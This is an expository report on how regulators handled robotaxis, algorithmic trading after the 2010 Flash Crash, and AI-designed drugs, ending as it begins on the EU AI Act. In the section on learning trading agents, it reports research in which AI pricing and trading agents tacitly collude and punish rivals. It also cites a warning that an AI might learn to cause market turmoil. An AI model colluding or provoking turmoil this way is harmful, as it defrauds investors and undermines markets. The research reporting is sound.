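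The DMV couldn't have learned from Waymo's safety statistics that cars were entering closed freeway lanes, because the statistics exclude freeways and a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything doesn't appear in a crash database. A car may ignore road closures many times before it kills a road worker, so regulators also need reports of near misses and traffic violations. Because California issues permits that it can amend, it could restrict the service to the roads where Waymo's record was good. A recall would have left the cars on the freeway while Waymo looked for a fix.

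Other governments are catching up. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a new Texas law sets safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles, after one Waymo car tried to go the wrong way in a Houston carpool lane and another drove into floodwater. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that states are also writing rules for driverless trucks as these move from testing to regular service, amid public opposition and lawsuits. In Congress, the California representative Kevin Mullin has proposed national standards to keep robotaxis out of the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). San Francisco's fire chief raised this problem three years earlier. *San Mateo Congressman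 Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026) traces the bill to recent incidents in which Waymo cars delayed emergency responders and worsened large traffic jams.

IIHS would start by getting better data. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its president, David Harkey, said the present system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and place, and whether anyone was supervising the car. They had to read hundreds of crash descriptions by hand, which they say will become impossible as fleets grow.

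### Britain's full regime

Britain passed its law on self-driving vehicles before it had a commercial self-driving service. In 2018 the government asked the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, for a review, and they reported in January 2022. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. Under the Act, the government must authorise a vehicle as self-driving before it may drive itself without human supervision, and a named company is responsible for how it drives. Operators of cars with nobody in charge on board need a licence. The person in the driver's seat of an authorised car is not liable for how it drives while it is driving itself. The Act also sets up independent investigators for incidents.

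The government planned to bring the whole regime into force in the second half of 2027, nine years after the review began. If Britain had waited for the 2024 evidence and then taken another nine years, it would have finished in 2033, though it might have moved faster by copying other countries' rules.

In the meantime the government has opened one part early. Since May 15, 2026, companies have been able to apply for permits to carry passengers in automated vehicles, with or without a safety driver. London's first such service, which Uber and the British company Wayve launched on September 3, did not use these permits. Wayve (2026) called it the country's first autonomous ride-hailing service, and every car has a licensed driver at the wheel. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that Transport for London, the city's transport authority, licensed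 the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, which makes the driver legally responsible throughout the journey. The trial is limited to 15 vehicles and one year, according to *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026). In early September no operator in London had completed the first stage of the new permit process.

The scheme was then less than four months old, so this may mean only that applications take time, but it may also mean that the old route was easier. London's authorities are still debating when to consent to driverless services. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses criteria that include road danger, congestion, accessibility and cooperation with the emergency services. San Francisco had to argue about several of these issues after the cars had arrived.

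The Act also sets a higher standard than the American comparisons. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which excludes the drunk and distracted drivers who lower the average. This meets the critics' main objection to Waymo's evidence, but compliance will be hard to measure. Police record which drivers in crashes were drunk, but nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so Waymo has been unable to calculate a crash rate for them. British regulators will have to rely more on tests and simulations, or find a way to estimate the missing mileage.

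## Algorithmic trading: oversight built after the crash

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides when to send an order to buy or sell, at what price and in what quantity, with little or no human involvement. A pension fund may use one to sell a large holding gradually over a day. In high-frequency trading, a much faster kind, professional firms trade with their own money over the quickest connections they can buy, send huge numbers of orders that they soon cancel, and try to end the day with almost no holdings. No American regulator had to approve a trading program before a firm switched it on, whereas California made driverless taxis wait for a permit.

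### What regulators knew in January 2010

On January 13, 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, voted unanimously to ask the public what to do about high-frequency trading. Trading speeds had gone "from seconds to milliseconds to microseconds" (SEC, 2010). The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) reported that estimates of high-frequency trading's share of stock market volume were typically 50% or higher. According to the release, the estimates varied widely partly because the term had no clear definition.

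The SEC worried mainly about liquidity, the supply of people willing to trade near the current price. Exchanges had traditionally relied on specialists, who received special privileges on the trading floor in return for a duty to help keep the market orderly. High-frequency firms had largely replaced them and had no such duty. Many earned money by offering to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and they often cancelled these offers within a second. The SEC asked whether the firms provided "phantom liquidity that disappears when most needed", and whether there was any evidence that they traded less in times of stress.

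Public comment closed on April 21, fifteen days before the crash. The SEC had identified the right danger, but it was asking others for the data that would have shown how serious that danger was. It had prepared one specific rule. On the same day as the consultation, *SEC initiates review of market structure issues* (Langton, 2010) reported a proposal to make brokers strengthen their risk controls before giving anyone direct access to an exchange.

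### A success that nobody had to report

Outsiders could recognise success in gene therapy and driverless cars, such as a child with a working immune system or a lower crash rate. But a trading algorithm succeeds when it makes money for its owner, who has a strong incentive to keep its method secret. Some algorithmic trading firms were not registered as brokers, so the SEC did not supervise them directly.

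The closest thing to a public announcement of success came in March 2014, when the high-frequency firm Virtu Financial filed to sell shares. Its prospectus disclosed that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days since the start of 2009. By then high-frequency firms had dominated the stock market for at least five years. A regulator that waited for a validated success would have started oversight four years after the crash. Market share was a better signal because exchanges could measure it without the firms' disclosures, but it did not indicate how the firms would behave in a panic.

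### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Worries about European government debt had made markets nervous that day. Buy orders fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, according to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010) by Gregg Berman, an SEC official who worked on the investigation.

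At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or speed. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of this size had taken the company more than five hours, according to the joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

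High-frequency traders were among the first buyers, but they never held much for long. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records that identified each account to study every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it. They classed an account as an intermediary if it bought and sold constantly but kept its holdings small, and called the 16 most active of these High Frequency Traders. Those 16 accounts made about 34% of all trades by volume on the three earlier days, but their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts. All the intermediaries together never held more than 6,000, less than a tenth of what the mutual fund company wanted to sell.

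The traders therefore soon had to sell again, often to one another. In one 14-second stretch just before the low point, according to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, which made the sell program sell faster because it set its pace by volume. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts. Shortly before then, the High Frequency Traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further.

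At 2:45:28 there were buy orders for only about 1,050 contracts, around 1% of the number that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to recover. Nobody at the exchange had to understand the cause of the fall, because staff had already decided how large a fall would trigger a pause.

Individual shares had no such safeguard. Traders had been buying cheap E-minis and selling the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market. Many firms that normally supplied liquidity there then reduced their trading or stopped. They told Berman's team that they suspected faulty data because prices were moving so fast, and that they were reaching their own risk limits. Procter & Gamble shares were down 23%, and a minute later 36%. Berman calculated that at the 23% discount, buyers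 across the whole market were offering less than $25 million for them. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, some at a penny a share. By about 3:08 most prices were back to normal, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

Regulators already had a rule for halting the whole stock market, introduced after the crash of 1987. It required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, but the Dow was down only about 9% at its lowest point. After 2:30 p.m., even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading.

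### Who was to blame

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency accounts traded in the same way during the crash as they had on the three days before. They compared second-by-second changes in each group's holdings with changes in price. When the market collapsed, this relationship changed for slower intermediaries but not for the High Frequency Traders. A regulator watching for unusual behaviour by the fastest firms would probably have seen nothing to worry about. The weakness was that these firms could hold only small positions, and a regulator could have measured that limit on any ordinary day.

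The stock market evidence was less favourable to the firms. Berman's team found that 17 high-frequency firms accounted for 40% to 50% of the money traded, as on other days. They took about as much liquidity as they supplied, became net sellers in the 15 minutes before the low point and traded much less afterwards. Berman concluded that they had not caused the fall but "did ride that wave down".

The data company Nanex later argued that the mutual fund company's sell program never sold at whatever price buyers were offering, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders, which do exactly that. In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. He had placed large E-mini sell orders that he intended to cancel, in order to push the price down, a practice known as spoofing.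 The CFTC said the resulting imbalance had contributed to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing, though many economists doubt that his orders mattered much that day.

### Why it took months to reconstruct minutes

The two agencies issued preliminary findings on May 18 and a final report on September 30, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Most of the delay came from collecting stock market data. The E-mini traded in one place, so the CFTC had all the E-mini data within a few weeks. But shares traded on many exchanges and private venues, each with its own record formats, and no combined record of orders existed. A dedicated SEC team began collecting data in June and did not have it in a single database until mid-August. Even then, the team mostly analyzed trading minute by minute, while the firms traded in thousandths of a second.

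The SEC had long relied on forms called blue sheets, in which brokers listed trades on request. These recorded only completed trades, not cancelled orders, so they were of little use for studying why buyers had vanished. SEC staff also had to interview trading firms, and held as many as three or four long interviews a day.

Berman told an industry audience that with a combined record, "I could have delivered this speech a few months ago". But regulators needed those months to rule out some popular explanations. Berman had expected to hear about technical disputes between exchanges, which turned out to matter little. If the SEC had written rules in May based on its first guesses, it might have fixed the wrong problem.

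### How long each measure took

The table shows when the main measures began to work. Not all of them were responses to the crash alone.

| Measure | First proposed | Working | Time after the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses in single stocks | May 2010 | June 2010 | 5 weeks |
| Market access rule | January 2010 | July 2011 | 14 months |
| Price limits for single stocks | April 2011 | April 2013 | 2 years 11 months |
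| Regulation SCI | March 2013 | November 2015 | 5 years 6 months |
| MiFID II (European Union) | October 2011 | January 2018 | 7 years 8 months |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | May 2010 | July 2024 | 14 years 2 months |
| Regulation AT | November 2015 | Never | Withdrawn June 2020 |

The fastest measure was a pilot, begun in June 2010, in which exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares if the price moved 10% in five minutes. It covered the S&P 500 first and the 1,000 largest companies soon after. Berman said that about a dozen pauses in the first few months had taught officials what to improve. In 2013 a system of price limits replaced these pauses. It stops trades outside a band around the recent average price, and pauses trading only if the price stays at the edge of the band.

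The replacement also had faults. On August 24, 2015, after a plunge in Chinese shares, it set off almost 1,300 trading pauses, many of them in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders struggled to price the funds while the shares inside them could not trade. The rule was provisional, and exchanges adjusted it afterwards.

Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in November 2014, requires exchanges, clearing houses and large private trading venues to test their systems, plan for failures and report serious disruptions to the SEC. It does not cover most of the brokers and trading firms that connect to them.

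The CFTC had the more ambitious plan for trading firms. Its Regulation AT would have required many of them to register, test their algorithms and give officials access to their source code without a subpoena. The firms regarded their code as their most valuable secret, and the access provision dominated the debate even after the CFTC softened it in 2016. In 2020 the agency dropped the proposal and adopted three short principles for futures exchanges on preventing, detecting and limiting disruptions from electronic trading. The futures market, where the Flash Crash began, therefore has some of the lightest new rules. It already had the five-second pause and complete records.

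The European Union went furthest. Its trading law, MiFID II, requires firms that use algorithms to notify their regulator, test the algorithms, limit the orders they can send and be able to cancel all their orders at once. High-frequency firms must keep records of every order. The law was due to apply in January 2017, but regulators and firms could not finish the data systems in time, so the EU postponed it by a year.

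### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Within three weeks of the crash, the SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail, or CAT, a single database that would track every order in American shares and stock options from the moment a broker receives it through every change, cancellation or trade. The SEC ordered the exchanges to build it in July 2012 and approved their plan in 2016. The exchanges hired a technology company, Thesys, which missed the first deadline. In 2019 they replaced it with a subsidiary of the brokers' own regulator, and in July 2024 they told the SEC that the system was complete.

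Officials improved older databases during the delay, so they still had some view of trading, but market activity also grew. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the 2016 plan was based on an estimate of about 14.6 trillion records a year. By 2024 the CAT was taking in 154 trillion. In options alone, the number of price quotes on a typical day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

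The SEC had expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year to run, and the exchanges first budgeted $248 million for 2025. *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, by the securities firms' trade association SIFMA, blames poor governance for large overruns. Growth in trading seems to explain much of the increase. The 2025 budget was over four times the estimate, but the system was handling more than ten times the expected data, so the cost per record was less than half what the SEC had predicted. The extra spending is still a burden, and the firms that pay for the CAT have an interest in lowering the cost.

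They have largely succeeded. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* reports that a federal appeals court struck down the funding arrangement in July 2025, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers. The SEC approved a first round of savings that September, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* (2025). In March 2026 it allowed the exchanges to delete data more than three years old, process data more slowly and cap their spending. SEC (2026) put the savings at $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget. The 2026 budget had already fallen to about $156 million.

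The other objection was privacy. Critics disliked a government database of what millions of people buy and sell, which would also have been a target for thieves. Between 2020 and January 2026 the SEC removed social security numbers from it, then names, addresses and years of birth. The CAT still gives each customer a code, so officials can follow one customer across brokers and exchanges, but they have to ask the brokers who the customer is. This slows investigations but doesn't make a crash harder to reconstruct, because officials can start from the anonymous codes.

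On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed taking over the database from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it. Congress would fund it from the federal budget, and brokers and exchanges would report much the same data as now, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The change would end the long disputes over who pays, but Congress could then cut the system's budget each year.

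Even a perfect Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) would not have shown the start of the Flash Crash, because it does not cover futures. Officials would still have needed to match it with the CFTC's records. But the CAT would have saved them most of the summer they spent on the stock market, and that time matters when investors want to know whether a crash could happen again the next day.

### Knight Capital: a rule already in force

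The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, makes brokers put automatic controls between their traders and the exchanges. The controls must block orders that exceed a preset financial limit or look like mistakes, and each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. Brokers had to follow its main provisions from July 2011.

A year later, on August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, started using new software. A technician had copied it to only seven of the eight servers that needed it. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting in the new software switched the old code on. The old code kept sending orders without registering that they had been filled. In 45 minutes, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks and lost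 more than $460 million. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails referring to the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but the limit was not connected to the system sending the orders. The rule was meant to close gaps like this. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the rule. Knight had already needed a $400 million rescue, and a competitor soon merged with it, so the fine gave it little further reason to be careful.

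The rule clearly failed in this case. It relied on the firm to check itself, and the SEC examined the controls only after the loss, much as the NIH learned of unreported illnesses in gene therapy trials only after a death. One failure does not make the rule useless, since nobody can count the mistakes that working controls prevented elsewhere. For example, in London in May 2022, a Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, and the rest went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. European share prices fell briefly. The controls prevented most of the damage, but the bank had no hard limit that would have rejected the whole order.

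The pauses in single stocks did not protect Knight either. They did not apply during the first 15 minutes of the trading day, when much of the damage happened. They also depend on price moves, and a firm can lose a fortune across 154 stocks without moving most of them by 10%.

### The case for having waited

Defenders of electronic trading argue that regulators would have made markets worse by acting on the signals in 2009. The best-known evidence comes from 2003, when the New York Stock Exchange automated the updating of its published prices, which clerks had done by hand. It automated a few stocks at a time, which made algorithmic trading easier in those stocks first. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), by Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, used this staggered timing to separate the effect of algorithms from other changes. It found that more algorithmic trading narrowed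 the spread, the gap between buying and selling prices that investors pay to trade, for large companies but had little effect for small ones. It also cautioned that its data came from a period of generally rising prices, so the benefits might not hold in a panic.

Some evidence also suggests what earlier rules might have done. In January 2010 the SEC asked whether firms should have to leave an order open for at least a second before cancelling it. Much of the market making that narrowed spreads relied on cancelling faster than that, so the rule might have driven it out. In 2012 Canada's regulator started charging firms according to the number of messages they sent, and high-frequency firms cut back. Malinova, Park and Riordan found that spreads then widened and ordinary investors paid more to trade.

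Other research limits how much credit the fastest traders deserve. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill used London Stock Exchange records that included failed orders, which ordinary data leave out. They found that firms raced to be first to trade at an out-of-date price about once a minute in each large company's shares, and that these races made up about a fifth of trading volume. They estimated that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by about 17%. So spreads fell with automation, but they could have fallen further. Trading in batches, another idea the SEC raised in 2010, is one way to end the races.

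Waiting was reasonable for rules about trading strategies, because the evidence was thin and a mistake could have been expensive, but it was a much worse choice for data collection. Researchers learned what happened in the E-mini because the CFTC already had account-level records. The records showed that the high-frequency firms had behaved normally, which weakens the case for the harsher proposals. A stock market database begun in 2005 would have provided the same kind of evidence, whether or not it favoured the industry.

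Waiting also let attention fade. *Equity Market Structure Review Takes Shape* (Flanagan, 2014) reports that SEC commissioner Michael Piwowar complained in late 2013 that the agency had "effectively abandoned" its 2010 consultation. The SEC had fixed the faults that the crash exposed and left most of its broader questions unanswered.

### Trading agents that learn

The algorithms of 2010 followed instructions written by people, but newer ones can learn for themselves which trades are profitable. The concern is that several might learn to stop competing. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Each program's only inputs were its own past profits and recent prices. Without communicating, the programs regularly settled on prices well above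 the competitive level. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the others punished it by cutting theirs, and then all of them gradually raised prices again.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated traders with private information about an asset's value. Competing traders would act on this information aggressively, and the price would soon reflect it. The learning agents instead traded cautiously, which increased their profits and made prices less accurate. In calm markets, they kept one another cautious by learning to trade aggressively as punishment when the price suggested that one of them had done so. In noisy markets, agents that had lost money by trading aggressively stopped trying it, so all of them became cautious without any such strategy.

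These are simulations with a few agents and a fixed set of rules, and Calvano and colleagues' programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. In a real market, a new firm could enter and take the profits. Learning time is now a weaker objection, because Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that pricing agents built on a language model reached high prices within a few hundred rounds. Nobody has shown that this happens on a stock exchange. The danger is plausible but there is little data, roughly as with high-frequency trading in January 2010.

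Regulators may also lack the authority to act. American law on price-fixing generally requires an agreement, and these agents never make one. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that an AI model might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it. Market manipulation rules usually require intent, which is hard to establish if no person had any.

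In February 2025 India's securities regulator told brokers to register their retail customers' algorithms with the exchanges and to label the resulting orders. The SEC moved in the other direction that June, when it withdrew 14 proposals from the previous administration, including one to extend Regulation SCI to large brokers like Knight.

To find this kind of collusion, officials would need to follow the same traders' orders for a long time and look for cautious trading interrupted by bursts of retaliation. European firms already have to record which algorithm is responsible for each order. Officials could use the CAT's customer codes to do the same search in American shares, but only for as long as the CAT keeps the orders, which since March 2026 can be as little as three years.

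## AI-designed drugs: a success that reaches an existing regulator

A new medicine, unlike a trading algorithm, cannot go on sale until a drug agency has examined trials in patients, whether a chemist or a computer program found the molecule. AI-designed drugs therefore went to regulators that already had the legal power to refuse them and staff used to reading trial data. If any field that uses AI can do without new oversight, drug design should be able to.

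Drug developers usually start with a target, such as a protein that drives a disease, and then look for a molecule that acts on it. Some software suggests targets, and other software generates molecules to fit them. Developing a drug can cost $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026), and companies hope the software will save time and money.

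After that, the path is the same as for any other medicine. Phase 1 trials test safety in a small group, often of healthy people. Phase 2 trials look for a good dose and early signs of benefit in patients, and phase 3 trials are meant to be large enough to show whether the drug works. Agencies authorise drugs on "demonstrated quality, efficacy and safety", according to *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote with the FDA. A badly designed molecule should fail these trials whether a person or an AI designed it. An AI-designed pill is also a familiar kind of product, so reviewers don't have to learn about a new one, as they did for gene therapy.

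### Rentosertib

The leading candidate for a first validated success is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. This disease scars the lungs, and existing drugs slow it but do not stop it. About 5 million people worldwide have it, and they live for three to four years on average after diagnosis, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a statement from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital that led the main rentosertib trial.

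Insilico Medicine, the drug's developer, describes it as the first drug with both a target and a molecule found by AI to show promising results in patients. One of the company's programs identified the target, TNIK, an enzyme that promotes scarring, and another designed a molecule to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to get from the target to a molecule ready for preclinical testing. The paper also describes a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people.

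*Nature Medicine* published the phase 2a trial in June 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 71 patients in China to four groups, which took 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, 60 mg once a day or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients continued their usual medicines. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the drug as safe and tolerable, with rare side effects that included liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium.

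The result that drew attention was an improvement in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that it rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group. Lung function normally only declines in this disease, so an increase would be remarkable if confirmed.

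There are several reasons to doubt that it will. Each group had only about 18 people, so a few unusual patients could shift an average. *Study Evaluating INS018_055 Administered Orally to Subjects With Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis (IPF)*, the registry record on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, lists safety and tolerability as the trial's primary objective. The headline figure comes from one of three doses, and testing several doses makes it more likely that one will look good by chance. Twelve weeks is short for a disease that lasts years. AJMC, a medical news outlet, reports that the quality-of-life data were largely inconclusive, although patients on 60 mg reported improvements in coughing. The researchers called for longer trials with more patients from around the world.

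Insilico sponsored the trial, and no drug regulator has yet licensed rentosertib based on it, so the result is a success signal rather than a first validated success. In June 2025 the company planned to skip phase 2b, the larger trial that usually settles the dose, and go straight to phase 3 in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of phase 3 on July 7, 2026. About 320 patients will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*. Even the first patients would not finish until July 2027, so the trial cannot support a licence before then.

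Insilico wrote in 2025 that the field was still "looking for its first big win". In July 2026 Bilodeau found that few AI-discovered drugs had reached clinical trials and that it was still unclear whether AI would produce better drugs. Those that had reached trials tended to do better than other drugs in phase 1, but that advantage might not last, because phase 1 reveals little about whether the software chose the right target, and many drugs fail because their target is wrong. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a treatment for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and the drug never got beyond an early-stage trial.

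### Guidance on AI in the evidence

A clinical trial can expose mistakes made by the software that designed a drug because the trial does not depend on that software. The trial is a weaker check if the company also uses AI to choose the patients, measure their progress or decide which of them need monitoring, because an error there can distort the trial. The FDA and EMA have concentrated on these uses of AI.

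The FDA's January 2025 draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, recommends seven steps for showing that a model is credible. A model is credible if evidence supports trusting its performance in a particular *context of use*, meaning the specific job it does and how much depends on it, so a model can be credible for one job but not another.

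The first step is to define the question the model will help answer, and the second is to define its context of use. The third is to assess the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. The FDA illustrates these steps with two hypothetical drugs.

| | Drug A, in a clinical trial | Drug B, in a factory |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which participants can safely go home after a dose? | Do the vials contain the right volume? |
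| Model's job | Predict who is at risk of a life-threatening reaction | Check images of every vial |
| Other evidence | None | Staff measure a sample from each batch |
| Influence of the model | High | Low |
| Consequence of an error | High | High |
| Risk | High | Medium |

In the fourth step, the company writes a plan to establish the model's credibility, describing the model, the training data and the tests, with more detail for riskier uses. The test data must be independent of the data used in development, and could come from a different trial or health system. If people will work alongside the model, the company should test how well they perform together. The fifth step is to carry out the plan, preferably after discussing it with the FDA, and the sixth is to record the results and any departures from the plan.

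The seventh step is to decide whether the model is good enough for its intended use. If it isn't, the company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test it more rigorously, add safeguards, change the modelling approach, or revise or abandon that use. FDA also wants companies to keep monitoring models that stay in use, for example in manufacturing, because performance can drift when new data differ from the training data.

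Much of this reuses existing knowledge. The first three steps draw on an engineering standard for computer models of medical devices. FDA had also consulted experts in 2022, received more than 800 comments on a discussion paper in 2023 and seen more than 500 submissions with AI components, according to its *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. In 2024 its drug center set up an AI Council to coordinate the work.

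EMA had moved slightly earlier, and its advice on large trials is stricter in places. Under EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024), a company must freeze its models before anyone learns which patients received the drug, and it may not use a model that keeps learning during the trial. For high-risk uses, the agency may ask for the full model architecture, the training data and the development logs. The ten joint EMA and FDA principles of January 2026 are much more general. They include having a clear context of use, documenting where data came from and re-evaluating models on a schedule.

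Regulators have been slow to finish detailed guidance. FDA had still not finalized its draft more than a year after comments closed in April 2025, according to Drug Discovery News. EMA (2026) told companies that very detailed rules might not be feasible because so much depends on context. On a web page from November 2026, FDA (2026) still describes a regulatory framework as "a key priority".

The delay in finalizing the guidance probably matters less than it would in a field without a regulator, because the FDA can already reject evidence it finds unconvincing. The guidance is not binding even when final, and mainly helps companies predict what evidence will convince the agency. Until it is final, companies and reviewers may disagree on what a company has to show about its model.

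### Early discovery and other exclusions

The FDA's draft guidance excludes AI in drug discovery, so it doesn't cover the software that found TNIK and designed rentosertib. pharmaphorum's *Regulating the invisible hand* explains that discovery happens well before any regulatory decision. The guidance does cover a company that uses a model's toxicity predictions to justify fewer animal studies. EMA reasons that AI in discovery can have a low regulatory impact if poor performance harms only the developer, who has paid for a useless molecule. Once a company uses the results as evidence for regulators, EMA expects it to follow the principles for nonclinical research.

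The exclusion is sensible as long as later tests would catch the errors, which is less certain when an error affects only some patients. EMA asks companies to check discovery data for bias against people with less common genetic variants. If a model learned mostly from one population, it might choose a target that matters less in another, and a trial in a single country could miss this. This is a good reason to test rentosertib outside China, but it doesn't require licensing the software.

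FDA's guidance also excludes AI that companies use for internal efficiency, such as drafting a submission, provided this use doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of studies. EMA wants close human supervision when language models write product information, because the models can make plausible errors. Neither agency's guidance covers someone who uses drug-design software to make a poison, since that person would never apply for a licence.

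### Could AI overwhelm the reviewers?

Even if existing rules are adequate, agencies may not have enough staff to apply them. If software can produce a promising molecule in 18 months, agencies might receive far more applications than they can review. The available figures show rapid growth, but they count only submissions with AI or machine learning components, not all applications. Eglovitch (2023), in *FDA sees rapid uptick in drug and biologic submissions with AI/ML components*, reports that the FDA's drug center received three such submissions in 2018, and Citeline's *FDA’s CDER Is Fostering Use Of Artificial Intelligence In Drug Development* reports 14 in 2020. Officials gave totals of 170 and 175 for 2022. By the time of a later talk, the total since 2016 had passed 800.

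These figures count submissions that used AI rather than AI-designed drugs. RAPS reports that most of the submissions were for cancer treatments and that companies often used AI to choose patients, predict outcomes or monitor safety after approval. A conventional drug counts if its maker used a model to select patients, while an AI-designed molecule with an entirely conventional trial might not. The figures show that reviewers need to understand AI, which supports the FDA's decision to write guidance, but they don't show that AI is increasing the number of drug candidates.

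The increase will probably be gradual. Faster design does not shorten a 52-week trial, and the need to pay for trials and find patients limits how many molecules go forward, however many the software generates. Agencies also see each drug several times before deciding whether to license it, so they would have some warning of a wave of candidates.

But the agency's workload can rise even if the number of new drugs entering trials does not. Suppose 100 drugs a year enter phase 1 and AI raises the number that pass from 50 to 80. The agency then has 60% more phase 2 trials to oversee. As with gene therapy, reviewers could be overstretched even if the agency licensed few more drugs.

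The FDA hopes to use AI to reduce its workload. It has introduced Elsa, a language model that helps staff write and summarise reports, and in December 2025 it announced plans to use AI agents in reviews and inspections. But Bilodeau's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026) reports that the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer have left, as has Makary, the former commissioner who championed this work. Tala Fakhouri, a contact for the FDA's 2025 draft, said it was now unclear who led or governed the agency-wide effort. Software that speeds up paperwork could help reviewers, but companies are using it too, which could give reviewers more to read. EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) lists drafting regulatory submissions among the uses that companies discussed with the agency.

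EMA gets some early warning by meeting companies to discuss new technology long before they apply for a licence. It says these meetings help it anticipate and prepare for what is coming, and drug discovery was among the topics in 2025. The FDA could get a similar warning by asking companies, at the meetings they request before their first human trial, whether software chose the target or designed the molecule. Companies could answer in a few minutes, and the FDA would learn, before applications arrived, whether AI was adding to the number of candidates.

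## Laws written before the evidence: the EU AI Act and American frontier AI laws

Companies developing AI-designed drugs had to convince an agency that could already refuse them, but no agency had that power over general-purpose AI models. OpenAI needed nobody's approval to release ChatGPT in November 2022, and any government that wanted authority over such models had to pass a law. The European Union wrote detailed duties into one very long law, which it had begun drafting before ChatGPT existed. California passed a much shorter law in 2025, mainly to find out what the companies were doing and what was going wrong, and New York and Illinois followed.

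### The EU AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal classified AI by use. It banned a few uses, such as governments scoring citizens on their behaviour. It allowed "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applicants, if the developer met requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. For chatbots, the main requirement was to make clear that they were machines.

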